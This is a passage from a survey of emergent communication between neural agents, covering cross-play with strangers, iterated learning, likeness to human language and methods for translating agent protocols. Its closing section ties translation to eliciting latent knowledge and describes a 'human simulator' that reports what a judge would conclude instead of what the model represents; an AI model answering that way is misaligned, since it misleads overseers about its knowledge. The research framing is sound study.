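- **Permutation.** The program shuffles the meanings of the symbols for each episode and keeps the shuffled order until the episode ends. Success with strangers rose to 96 per cent when all five symbols took part. Training took longer as more of them did.
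- **Mutation.** The program replaces individual symbols at random while the teacher is teaching. Replacing 30 per cent of them raised success with strangers to 98 per cent. Replacing all of them gave only 49 per cent, because the teacher never learned to send different symbols for different observations.

Permuting all the symbols is a form of Other-Play, since the symbols are interchangeable. The teacher can use one fixed code, while the student learns to follow whatever code the examples establish. With mutation, the teacher also has to detect which symbols reached the student and adjust its final message.

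Neither remedy makes separate runs converge on the same dictionary. A person who watched the examples could read the final message, but those translations might be wrong in the next episode. The method also requires a period when both agents know what the symbols refer to, which many tasks lack.

### What a cost or noise can settle

If all symbols are interchangeable and strangers have no time to teach each other, Other-Play has no option that stands out, as the 0.9 lever did, for agents to choose. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) made some referents more common than others and some of the sender's actions take more energy. Agents can then coordinate by using the lowest-energy action for the most common referent, the next lowest for the next most common, and so on.

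There were five referents and 17 actions. One action carried the smallest penalty, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with equal penalties within each group. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 95 per cent with their training partners but 24 per cent with agents they had not trained with, because each pair had made its own choice of actions within the groups. The researchers compared separately trained pairs to find which actions were interchangeable, and then applied Other-Play. The table shows this method's success with new partners.

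| | Referents equally common | Some referents more common |
|---|---|---|
| All actions free | 20% | 27% |
| Some actions cost more | 20% | 93% |

Always guessing the most common referent would score 20 per cent in the first column and 44 per cent in the second. Therefore, neither a penalty alone nor unequal frequencies alone helped agents that had not trained together.

In Chaabouni's game with 1,000 referents, a penalty on message length can only partly determine the protocol. In the shortest possible code, length determines the message for only the most common referent. The next 39 referents share 39 messages of equal length, which the agents can assign in 39!, or about 2 × 10^46, ways. A protocol can therefore follow Zipf's law as closely as possible and still be unintelligible to an agent trained with a different partner.

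Noise does not solve this problem either. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) had agents signal ten referents by moving the joints of a simulated body. Noise in the movements kept the signals for different referents distinct, but agents that had not trained together still could not interpret them reliably, even when agents were penalised for using energy and some referents were more common. The researchers then trained a new observer on some of the senders and tested it on others. When all receivers saw only how much energy a movement took, the observer was right about 34 per cent of the time, the same as always guessing the most common referent. Its success rose to 61 per cent when the senders first practised using little energy and their original partners saw the full movements.

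Agents that weren't trained together may communicate more easily if a signal resembles what it refers to. *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026) reports that agents from separately trained groups could understand each other's sketches, and that they understood them better when the sketches looked more like the images they described.

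## What makes protocols more like human language?

Reward does little to favour a readable code over an unreadable one, so researchers have tried adding conditions under which human language developed. People have far fewer words than things to say, children have to learn the language from scratch, and speakers have many partners and a varied world to talk about. Under these conditions, the statistics of the messages could come to resemble those of human text, such as how often symbols recur and which ones follow which. The parts of messages could also come to stand for things that people have words for. A protocol can resemble human text statistically even if its parts don't have such meanings.

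### Fewer symbols than meanings

Agents with a symbol for every meaning don't need to combine symbols. In Kottur's question game, agents with 64 symbols for 64 objects developed a codebook. Bailey and colleagues conclude from their review that a shortage of symbols is clearly necessary for compositional protocols to emerge.

A strict limit can backfire, though. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, agents moved among coloured landmarks, and each had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to the red one. When Mordatch and Abbeel allowed only a very small vocabulary, training got stuck on codes that merged different concepts. They therefore allowed 20 symbols but made rare ones expensive. Each time an agent sent symbol k, the agents' reward changed by

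log [ n_k / (α + n − 1) ]

where n_k is the number of times agents had used that symbol, n is the number of symbols they had sent in total, and α is a constant that leaves room for new symbols. A symbol that makes up 20 per cent of all use costs about 1.6 each time. If agents split its meaning between two synonyms with 10 per cent each, every use costs about 2.3. The term therefore discourages synonyms, which ordinary reward tolerates.

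The agents used many symbols early in training and then settled on roughly as many as they needed. When they had to address one another, they developed three symbols for the agents, as well as symbols for colours and actions. A typical message meant "go to, red, blue agent". The order of the symbols carried no meaning, but "go to" usually came first because the receiver could start moving before it knew where to go.

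Both the penalty and an extra reward for predicting other agents' goals influenced these messages. The symbols also didn't work exactly like words. When several landmarks had the same colour, the receiver went to the middle of them, whereas a person would probably pick one or ask.

Another penalty had the opposite effect in a 2020 study by Luna and colleagues, described in a review by Bailey and colleagues. Agents penalized for both long messages and varied symbols became worse at describing new combinations. The reviewers attribute this to the length penalty, since other work suggests that longer messages help compositionality while larger vocabularies usually harm it. If so, the length penalties that give protocols human-like word lengths may also make them less compositional.

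Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* that a channel can be too narrow for a readable code. Their reconstruction game had a million possible objects, each with six attributes of ten values, and messages were strings of bits. An arbitrary numbering of the objects fits into 20 bits, because 2^20 is just over a million, but the agents have to store a million entries. A readable code, with a separate block of bits for each attribute, has only 60 entries but needs 24 bits, because each of the six attributes needs four bits to encode ten values.

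The researchers expected small networks to find a compositional code, because they could not store a memorised one, and very large networks to memorise. They varied the messages from 19 to 25 bits and the networks from about 72,000 to 1.5 million parameters (weights), with ten runs per setting. No network succeeded with 20 bits or fewer. Larger networks could succeed with somewhat fewer than 24 bits, which is too few to fit a code with separate blocks. At 24 bits, the best runs produced perfectly compositional codes at every network size above the minimum.

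Even the largest networks rarely memorised. In one exception, a run with 971,400 parameters got every training object right and every validation object wrong. Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether their networks were still too small to store a million entries or were somewhat biased towards regular codes. Bailey and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, that a compositional code is sometimes easier to learn than a list.

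### Codes that newcomers can learn

In the theory of iterated learning, which the linguist Simon Kirby developed, languages become regular because each generation has to learn them from the one before. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, note that mathematical models and experiments with people support this idea, and that Ren and colleagues obtained the same result with neural networks in 2020. One generation goes roughly as follows:

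1. The program creates a new sender and receiver with random weights.
2. For a limited time, the new agents learn from the previous generation's protocol.
3. They then play the game with each other for reward, and the protocol may change further.
4. Their protocol becomes the lesson for the next generation.

The second step filters out codes that are hard to learn. Suppose there are 64 objects, with three attributes of four values each, and a newcomer sees the messages for 32 of them. If the code has one word for each of the twelve values, the sample will almost certainly contain all twelve words, and the newcomer can work out the remaining messages. If every message is an arbitrary label, the newcomer can't work out the other 32 and has to make up new labels for them. After five generations, only about two of the original 64 labels would be left.

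When an agent makes up a new message, it is likely to reuse parts of messages it has already learned, because neural networks tend to respond to similar inputs in similar ways. Regular patterns therefore spread, even though no agent has the goal of making the code regular.

This explanation works only if compositional codes are easier for new agents to learn. Chaabouni and colleagues trained new receivers in 2020 and found that this was mostly true. Across several channel sizes, average correlations between learning speed and compositionality ranged from 0.59 to 0.79, depending on the measure and the type of receiver. These averages probably overstate the effect, because they seem to leave out settings where the correlation was not significant.

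A simpler method is to keep the sender and periodically replace the receivers. A sender whose code is easy to learn loses less reward while the new receivers are learning it. According to Bailey and colleagues, Li and Bowling found in 2019 that this worked better the more receivers they replaced at once, up to all of them. This is probably because a sender that still has many experienced receivers loses little reward when a few new ones misunderstand it.

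Bailey and colleagues consider receiver resets the most effective and best-explored way to keep receivers from overfitting. In Rita's game with a million objects, resets nearly doubled topographic similarity. At least one study found that replacing the sender as well helped even more.

The results with images are less consistent. Bailey and colleagues cite a study by Perkins in which iterated learning raised topographic similarity, but accuracy on new images sometimes fell as similarity rose. They suggest the agents may have settled on a regular set of concepts other than the one the test required. A code that networks learn easily may also be hard for people. In Kharitonov and Baroni's experiment, receivers quickly learned a code made of sums and differences when the task required sums and differences.

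Boldt and Mortensen argue that iterated learning casts doubt on much other research. Most studies of compositionality keep the same agents throughout, so they leave out a process that might matter more than the factors they vary, such as network size.

### More partners

A sender that communicates with many receivers cannot rely on the habits of any one of them. Experiments with people suggest that larger groups develop more systematic languages, but the effect has been hard to reproduce with neural networks.

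Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, trained up to 50 senders and 50 receivers in changing pairs. The receiver had to find the target among 1,024 images. The table shows success on new images.

| Training | Faces | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One pair (average of ten runs) | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| Best of ten separate pairs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| Ten pairs, mixed | 91.1% | 95.8% |
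| Fifty pairs, mixed | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| Fifty pairs, mixed, with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |

The fairest comparison for a group of ten is the best of ten separate pairs, because both take about the same amount of computation. The larger groups had no consistent advantage in this comparison, but they did better when the program regularly picked the most successful of several senders and trained the others to copy its messages.

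Members of the mixed groups still learned to understand one another, unlike agents from separate pairs. The groups' scores show this because they cover every combination of the senders and receivers tested. A translator would presumably need one dictionary for such a group instead of one for each pair.

In a 2022 study, Rita and colleagues proposed that the effect might be missing for another reason, which is that simulated agents are usually all alike, whereas people differ. When the researchers gave agents unequal learning speeds, larger groups did develop more stable and structured protocols.

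In these experiments, each agent either sends or receives messages. Group size has a much clearer effect when every agent does both, as in the game in *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Two agents move around a grid of 25 squares that contains two items. Each agent can see the value of only one item, and both must pick up the more valuable one at the same moment. At every step, each agent sends one of four symbols. The researchers tested each trained agent with other trained agents and with an exact copy of itself.

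| Training | Success with others | Success with own copy | Similarity of agents' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.22 |
| Two agents, sometimes paired with themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.60 |
| Three agents | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.53 |

The first pair used a different code in each direction, so neither agent could understand its own messages. With three agents, each has to understand and be understood by two others, which makes a common code the simplest solution.

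The researchers also arranged 15 agents in a ring, where each trained with its two neighbours and with itself. Communication success and the similarity of the agents' protocols declined gradually with distance around the ring, much as human dialects differ more the farther apart they are spoken. But structure did not increase steadily with group size. The highest topographic similarity came from two agents that also trained with themselves, and Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues warn that such a code may be overfitted to one partner.

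### Larger tasks

Small games can hide differences between protocols. In their 2022 experiments, Chaabouni and colleagues trained agents on ImageNet with 64, 256 or 1,024 candidate images. When tested with 16 candidates, all the agents were right more than 99.7 per cent of the time. With 1,024 candidates, agents trained with 64 were right 87.4 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for those trained with 256 and 96.1 per cent for those trained with 1,024. Vague messages are more likely to fail when there are many candidates, because they fit more of the wrong images.

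The extra detail was also useful for other tasks. The researchers froze senders trained on photographs of faces and taught new receivers to identify the person in each photograph from the sender's message. Receivers succeeded 15.5 per cent of the time if the sender had trained with 16 candidates, and 44.0 per cent if it had trained with 1,024. Another new receiver learned to draw the face from the message. Its blurry pictures showed gender, make-up and hair colour fairly well, but not whether the person was smiling.

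These messages therefore carried information that people would recognise, but there was no sign that larger tasks made their parts more readable. Topographic similarity did not rise with the number of candidates and did not correlate significantly with success on new images. The researchers say the agents may have had a regular code for features that no one had labelled, such as the shape of a forehead.

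The protocols also depended on their training images. When agents trained on ImageNet had to communicate about faces, average success fell from 96.0 to 36.7 per cent. Two pairs scored 27.9 and 68.5 per cent on faces, although their ImageNet scores had been within a quarter of a percentage point of each other.

Even these experiments are small by the standards of current AI. Bailey and colleagues ran the code published with the studies in their review and estimate that most of the senders have fewer than 5.6 million parameters, the size of a vision model designed for mobile phones. They warn that methods that help in small, simple settings may have no effect in larger ones, or even do harm.

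### Richer worlds

Agents that act in a world have reasons to talk about places, times and routes. In *Learning to cooperate* (Kajić, Aygün and Precup, 2020), a sender saw a goal on a small grid and sent one symbol to a receiver, which had to walk there from the centre. In an empty room the goal could be in any of 24 squares, but agents stopped improving once they had about eight or nine different messages. Eight well-chosen routes are together enough to reach every square by a shortest path, so the receiver only had to know which route to take.

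With fewer messages, the symbols covered larger areas, and some had simple translations such as "left of the centre". The walls affected which areas shared a symbol. When several senders each contributed a symbol without knowing the others' symbols, some meant "left", "up" or "upper left room", terms people might well use to give directions. The similarity probably comes from the task, since walls and shortest routes make the same distinctions useful to agents and people.

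Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues designed a second game to make agents refer to things they could no longer see. Two items appeared at different times, and the agents had to collect them in the order they appeared. The agents could exchange messages only when standing next to each other, by which time the items might be out of sight. Groups of three learned to succeed 97.5 per cent of the time.

Simple classifiers could predict from the messages, better than chance, when and where the items had appeared. Linguists call the ability to refer to absent things displacement. However, the classifiers needed thousands of labelled examples and used the whole sequence of symbols an agent sent. The messages therefore contained the information, but the agents did not necessarily have words for "earlier" or "on the left".

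Tasks can also vary in what is worth mentioning. Bailey and colleagues describe a game by Ohmer and colleagues in which the sender knew which attributes would distinguish the target from the distractors. The agents learned to mention only those attributes and to mark the others as irrelevant. People similarly say "the red one" when colour is enough to identify an object. But the experimenters had supplied the attributes and specified which ones mattered.

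### Scoring likeness to human language

The 2024 review found that researchers had studied many separate features of human language but that no one had tried to reproduce it as a whole. Boldt and Mortensen took a step in that direction themselves in 2025 by searching for the protocol with the best score on XferBench, a test they had developed earlier. The test works as follows:

1. The program shows random objects to a trained sender and collects 15 million symbols of its messages.
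2. A language model with about 60 million parameters learns to predict the next symbol in this collection.
3. The same model then trains on a small amount of text in a human language, just two million tokens (words or pieces of words).
4. The score measures how badly the model predicts further text in that language, averaged over ten languages from Basque to Urdu. Lower scores are better.

If practice on a protocol prepares the model well for human text, the two presumably have patterns in common.

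The search used an ordinary referential game with lists of attributes as input. It varied ten settings, including the number of attributes and distractors, vocabulary size, message length and network size. Over four rounds and 1,171 trials, the researchers narrowed the search to the most promising values. They used only Danish for these trials because its score almost perfectly predicts the average.

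The best protocol came from a game with eleven attributes of six values each, 23 distractors, 9,721 available symbols and 16-symbol messages. Larger networks and longer training also helped. The large vocabulary is consistent with the evidence that symbols should be scarce, because the game had about 363 million possible objects and each symbol still had to serve for many of them. The most successful protocols used only about a thousand of the available symbols.

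The three best protocols scored better than every earlier protocol in the comparison, but remained well behind French, Arabic and Mandarin. They also beat Hindi, the only other human language tested, but this means little because the test split Hindi into more than twice as many tokens as French, so its fixed number of tokens contained much less Hindi text. With a different method of splitting, Hindi, French and Mandarin scored about the same.

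Protocols with more varied symbols tended to score better (the correlation was −0.57, negative because lower scores are better). But a search that maximised variety produced worse scores than one that optimised the test score directly, so variety alone was not enough. The best protocols also lacked the long tail of rare words found in human languages. Many of their symbols were about equally common, and the rest hardly appeared. Boldt and Mortensen find this unsurprising, since every attribute value in the game was equally common.

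XferBench measures the statistics of messages, not their meanings. The language model receives no information about the objects, and it does not carry over what it learned about individual symbols when training switches to human text. Boldt and Mortensen also tested sequences generated by fixed rules, which referred to nothing, and some of these scored well.

The score cannot distinguish a compositional code from a holistic one that uses the same messages. If all objects are equally common, randomly reassigning a perfectly regular protocol's messages among them would not change how often each message appears. The score would therefore stay the same, even though a short dictionary could no longer translate the messages.

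## Can the protocols be translated into human language?

Machine translation between human languages usually learns from sentences paired with their translations. No such pairs exist for a code that two networks have just invented, and no one speaks both the code and a human language. Asking people to describe what the sender saw only partly solves this problem, because a person may name an object's colour when the sender reported its position. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a correct translation before they look for one.

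### Matching beliefs

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, proposed that two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same belief about what the sender observes. Their agents sent vectors of 64 real numbers, but the definition works for discrete symbols too. A listener's belief is a probability for each state the sender might be in:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

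Here z is the message, x_a is what the sender observes and x_b is what the listener observes. The mismatch between an agent's message z and a human phrase z′ is

q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ]

The divergence D_KL is 0 if the two beliefs are identical and grows as they move apart. E averages it over the situations in which the two messages are likely to occur. The translation of z is the phrase with the smallest q, which the program finds as follows:

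1. It samples situations from the game, along with other states the sender might have been in.
2. It estimates how likely the agent would be to send z in each of those states, and from this it calculates what a listener should believe after receiving z.
3. It does the same for each human phrase, using a model fitted to things people said when describing or playing the game.
4. It picks the phrase whose belief is closest on average.

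This requires examples of agents communicating and examples of people communicating, but no one has to match them up.

Two messages could instead count as having the same meaning if they make a listener act the same way. Andreas and colleagues use three shapes to show that this can give a different translation. One language has a word for each shape, including "hexagon". The other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull one lever for a large shape and another for a small one. "Few" fits only one shape, which is large, while "many" fits both the hexagon, which is large, and a small shape. "Hexagon" would therefore translate as "few", because both words lead the listener to pull the lever for large shapes.

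| Translation of "hexagon" | What the listener believes | Divergence | Chance of pulling the right lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| many | Hexagon or small shape, equally likely | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ½ |
| few | The other large shape, for certain | Infinite | 1 |

Matching beliefs gives the true translation "many", which leaves the listener guessing between the levers, while matching actions gives "few", which always leads to the right lever even though it is false. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand what the agents represent, and a translation that works by misleading the listener wouldn't help with that.

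### What the guarantee is worth

Choosing beliefs over actions might reduce the reward, so Andreas and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. They assumed that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the listener always takes the best action given its belief. If q is at most D, then a listener who relies on the translation earns, on average, at most √(2D) less than one who knows the sender's language.

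The proof uses the standard result that if two beliefs have a divergence of D, their probabilities for any set of states differ by at most √(D/2). The expected reward of any action therefore changes by at most that much between the two beliefs. The proof applies this bound twice, once to the action the listener would have taken and once to the action it takes instead, for a total of 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

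For "hexagon" and "many", D is ln 2, so the bound allows a loss of √(2 × 0.69), or 1.18. The loss can't exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here. It is informative only when D is below 0.5. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 0.1 would require a D of 0.005 or less. If the agent's message identified the state with certainty, the human phrase would have to leave the listener at least 99.5 per cent sure of that state, and ordinary descriptions are rarely that exact.

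Another result is more useful in practice. People may play the same game in different ways. Some drivers might report their exact position, for example, and others their position relative to something else. If the agents' strategy exactly matches one group's, and the groups use different phrases, belief matching will pick that group's phrases, however rare they are. A conventional system would pick whatever people most often said in the same situations, even if it was uninformative.

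### The driving game

Andreas and colleagues tested the method in a game where two drivers who could not see each other had to reach their goals without colliding. They recorded nearly 400 games between pairs of people, who exchanged more than 2,000 messages. To test a translation, they gave a listener the translated message and two possible states, and asked which one the sender had been in, so guessing would be right half the time. In place of a human listener they used a simple statistical model, which agreed with people's judgements 77 per cent of the time in this game.

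| How the message reached the listener | Listener is a model human | Listener is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| From a sender with the same language | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Translated by matching beliefs | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Translated as the likeliest human or agent message | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Translated at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Belief matching was the only method that beat chance. But its translations kept only about a quarter of the advantage that a human message gave the model human, and about a third of the advantage that one agent's message gave another agent. It is unclear from these scores whether the translator chose badly or people had no phrase for what the agents were communicating.

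The effect on play was also modest. The researchers replayed a human driver's recorded moves and translated the driver's messages for an agent in the other car. The agent's average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with the likeliest message and 1.35 with random translations. Two agents playing together earned 1.93, but some of that difference may be because a recording cannot react to what the other car does.

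Translation worked much better in a game about colours, for which people have plenty of words. The model human did slightly better there with translated agent messages than with people's descriptions. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a more effective way to describe colours and that the translation preserved it. In a similar game with photographs of birds, the translations suggested that the agents relied on coarse attributes such as size and colour.

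### Learning from captions

If agents look at photographs that already have captions, each message can be paired with a human description of the same image. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, trained an ordinary translation model on such pairs from 50,000 captioned photographs. They wanted to score protocols rather than read them, by predicting how much practice on a protocol would help a language model learn a human language. XferBench later measured a similar benefit.

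They compared 200 snapshots of protocols from different runs and stages of training. The translation score correlated with the benefit at 0.76 for Romanian and 0.83 for Hebrew. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.74 for success in the game, and only 0.03 and 0.003 for topographic similarity. How easily a protocol translates therefore seems to reflect something that topographic similarity doesn't measure, although the translation score predicted the benefit only a little better than success in the game did.

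Yao and colleagues also printed the messages for twelve photographs and noted some possible patterns. The messages for all four indoor scenes began with at least two copies of symbol 1777, and none of the messages for outdoor scenes did. The messages for two photographs of aeroplanes and one of a man on a wheeled vehicle began with symbol 2340, which might therefore mean something like "transport". But the messages for an aeroplane beside a truck and for a row of parked bicycles began with 1777.

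A translator trained on captions learns which descriptions tend to go with a message, but those descriptions may not match what the message means. Suppose a symbol marks bright images, and most of the bright images show beaches. The translator would learn to translate the symbol as "beach" and would usually score well. The mistake would be noticeable only if a bright image showed something else, or if someone tested what the receiver does with the symbol.

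### Translation without pairs

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) gave a translation system a collection of agents' messages and a collection of English captions, without pairing them. The system began as a language model trained on English and then practised on both collections. In one exercise, it had to repair corrupted sentences. In another, it translated a message into English and back, and training rewarded it for recovering the original.

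The messages came from referential games with nine distractors. Each message had six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. In four versions of the game, the researchers varied how the distractors related to the target:

- **Category:** the distractors showed the same kind of thing as the target, such as other giraffes.
- **Supercategory:** they came from the same broad group, such as a cow when the target was a giraffe.
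- **Random:** they could be any photographs.
- **Inter-category:** each came from a different category, and none from the target's.

The table shows two measures of translation quality. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human caption. Each photograph had five captions, and the researchers kept the best match. The CLIP score, which comes from a network trained on images and text, measures how well a sentence fits the photograph itself.

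| Source of messages | Success in the game | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Supercategory | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Random | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

Real captions had a CLIP score of 0.29, so the translations closed between 18 and 29 per cent of the gap between untrained agents' messages and real captions. Harder games did not produce more translatable messages, although Levy and colleagues had expected them to. The inter-category game gave the best translations, perhaps because agents had to distinguish between categories that people also use.

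The system also did poorly on a human language. When Levy and colleagues trained it on about 30,000 Chinese captions, its translations into English had a BLEU score of 5.65, lower than for any of the four protocols. It turned a Chinese caption about two zebras strolling on grassland into "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." A system that scores in this range can therefore describe the general scene correctly but name the wrong animal.

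#### Details from the English model

The translator has learned what English captions usually look like, and it can fill gaps in a message with likely details. One translation ended with "and a mouse" although the photograph showed no mouse. Levy and colleagues suspect that the system had learned to produce captions of a certain length and added words to reach it.

An invented detail is harder to spot when it happens to be right. In the category game, one message consisted of symbol 44 followed by five copies of symbol 53. The system translated it as "Two men are playing a video game together", exactly matching a human caption. The researchers chose their examples from the 1,000 best-scoring translations. The message may stand for that whole scene, or it may mean something much vaguer, such as "people indoors", for which the system supplied the most typical caption.

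Untrained agents are a weak comparison for this purpose, because the system could barely produce sensible English from their messages. Shuffling a trained sender's messages among the photographs and scoring the translations again would be more informative. Any score that remained would come from the system's knowledge of captions, not from the messages.

Some evidence does not depend on the English model. Levy and colleagues took photographs that each showed a single labelled kind of object and sorted them by the message the sender gave them. For 67 per cent of messages, more than half of the photographs belonged to the same one of twelve broad groups, such as animals, and for 23 per cent, more than nine tenths did. The messages therefore carried information about human categories, though often not precisely enough to justify translating them into full sentences.

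#### One vision network and many codes

Some of those categories may have come from the vision network that the sender and receiver shared. Like the one in the earlier photograph games, it was trained on ImageNet's human labels. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how general their results are. The English captions also described the same collection of photographs that the agents saw, which gave the system advance information about the messages' likely subjects.

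Each protocol also needed its own translator, which took about 48 hours to train. Levy and colleagues ran the same game from different random starting points and translated messages about the same test photographs. How well a photograph's message translated from one protocol was almost uncorrelated with how well it translated from another. They conclude that every run produces a distinct language. This agrees with the failures in cross-play described earlier, but noise in the translator could also lower the correlation. Training two translators on the same protocol would show how much of the variation comes from the translator.

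Levy and colleagues suggest testing a translation by translating a message into English and back, then checking whether the receiver can still use the result. This may be the best test, because if the receiver still picked the right photograph, the English would have to contain whatever the receiver needs. Their system can already translate captions into the agents' symbols, with a BLEU score of 39 for the category game, but many of those messages are mostly one repeated symbol, which makes a partial match easy.

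*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* suggests training one language model on a mixture of human text and messages from agents in complex worlds. This approach is similar and could have the same weakness, since a model that knows human text well can produce a plausible sentence from very little information.

### When unpaired translation is possible

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) worked out conditions under which a language can be translated without a single matched example. They had sperm whales in mind, but their theory assumes little about the source language. The translator has a collection of messages and a way to judge how plausible any English sentence is. It considers many possible dictionaries and picks the one that makes the translations most plausible overall.

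The example uses three Welsh sentences and four English ones about which animals eat which. The word "siarc" appears twice in one of the Welsh sentences, and the only English sentence that repeats a word is "sharks eat sharks", so "siarc" probably means "shark". "Eog" is the only other animal that a "siarc" eats, so it should mean "salmon", and "bennog", which an "eog" eats, should mean "herring". The pattern of who eats whom is irregular enough to identify each animal.

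Goldwasser and colleagues turned this into a model in which each language is a random network of such facts. Leaving out constant factors, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most about

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m)

Here m is the number of source sentences, r is the number of things the source language has words for, and n is the number of things English has words for. d is the average number of facts about each thing, and α is how far the two languages agree on the facts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

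Giving the translator more sentences reduces only the second term. The first remains because some parts of the network may look alike. If three animals eat one another in a circle, for example, the translator cannot tell which is which from the facts alone. Doubling the number of facts about each thing halves the first term, and halving the agreement quadruples it. In this model, complex languages are easier to translate than simple ones because they provide more facts that can rule out a wrong dictionary.

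In a second model, the source language need not have any word-like parts. The two languages share only things that nobody would say in either, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Translation can still succeed if wrong translation rules would sometimes produce such nonsense and the source language is complex compared with the correct rule.

By this standard, many emergent protocols are close to the worst case. Suppose agents used one of the readable three-symbol codes counted earlier for a world of 64 equally common objects. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the dictionary would make no translation less plausible, and neither would any other reassignment of attributes and values, so all 82,944 such dictionaries are equally plausible. More messages would never help a translator choose among them, but someone who could see the objects would need only a few examples.

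Photographs are more favourable to translation because some combinations appear in them far more often than others. For example, they show people riding skateboards, but not giraffes doing so. But the messages in these games are short and unconnected, which gives a translator few chances to catch its mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that in a longer text, a translator that wrongly turned "reef" into "ocean basin" would eventually put sea turtles where they do not live.

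Their results also rest on strong assumptions. The correct dictionary has to be among those the translator considers, and the bounds cover how much data is enough but not how long the search would take. A plausible result also doesn't prove that the translation is correct. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a case in which two beings talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

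### Dictionaries and rules

A translator that knows what each message was about can use that knowledge instead of relying on plausibility. In *Concept-Best-Matching*, Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024) used labelled objects to build a dictionary with one human concept for each symbol. Their program counts how often each symbol occurs with each concept, then finds the one-to-one pairing that covers the most occurrences. The score is the share of occurrences that this pairing covers.

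Suppose a sender describes each of ten red objects and ten blue ones with a single symbol. It uses *a* for eight of the red objects and *b* for the other two and all the blue ones. The best pairing, *a* for red and *b* for blue, covers 18 of the 20 cases and scores 0.9. If the sender instead used *a* and *c* equally often for red, the best pairing would cover only 15 cases and score 0.75, although a person could easily learn all three symbols. The score therefore penalises synonyms, which *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* found to be common.

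Carmeli and colleagues used games like Mu and Goodman's, in which several targets share a concept. One game had 50 concepts, made up of five attributes with ten values each. They compared Gumbel-softmax with a quantized channel, in which each symbol is a short string of bits.

| Concepts in each description | Channel | Different symbols used | Success | Matching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gumbel-softmax | 18 | 86% | 0.38 |
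| 1 | Quantized | 50 | 92% | 0.73 |
| 4 | Gumbel-softmax | 36 | 63% | 0.24 |
| 4 | Quantized | 64 | 77% | 0.23 |

In the best case, a dictionary of 50 entries gave the right concept for 73 per cent of the sender's symbols. When descriptions combined several concepts, a dictionary covered less than a quarter of occurrences. That coverage may be little better than chance, because the program that pairs symbols with concepts finds some matches even in meaningless messages.

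The dictionary also shows where the protocols fell short. In a simpler game with 17 concepts, the sender used eleven symbols, and the program matched ten of them to concepts, leaving seven concepts without a symbol. The agents in the larger game had only 18 symbols for 50 concepts, so they also had to use some symbols for several concepts, as in partial pooling. A single score such as topographic similarity would not have revealed these problems. *CtD* (2026), a later paper on compositional messages, uses the matching score as one of its five measures.

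*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* describes a program that looks for rules instead of single words. The program groups messages by one attribute of the image, such as the first shape, and looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same in all messages across all groups. The result is a list of patterns, each linked to the attribute values that go with it.

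The program found between 6 and 10 rules per sender in a game with images of two simple shapes, depending on how the agents processed the images. In one protocol, seven of the ten positions in a message always held the same symbol. If the other three all held symbol 10, both shapes were filled and different, but the message did not indicate which was the square and which was the circle. No rule described whether one shape was above or beside the other. These agents picked the right image only 24 per cent of the time, so even an accurate translation of their messages could not have been very informative.

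In a second game, which used photographs of people, animals and round objects, the agents succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, but their messages were largely holistic. One sender, for example, used a whole string of symbols to mean "skateboarding". The program found 12 to 25 rules per sender, while the photographs had 96 different attributes in total.

The program reports only strict rules, so the absence of a rule is hard to interpret. It would not report a symbol that appeared in nine tenths of the messages about shapes side by side, although a person would find that symbol a useful clue. Both this program and Carmeli's need people to list the possible meanings beforehand, so they can find only the human concepts on that list. Neither checks whether the receiver understands the symbols in the same way.

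### Eliciting what a model knows

Andreas and colleagues point out that any network that encodes an input and then decodes it can be treated as two players in a communication game. Belief matching could therefore apply to a single model's internal states as well as to messages between agents. This connects translation to an AI safety problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to extract information that a model contains but its ordinary outputs do not reveal.

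In 2021, Christiano and colleagues distinguished a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, from a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026). The two give the same answers whenever the judge can see everything relevant, so training on those cases does not favor one over the other.

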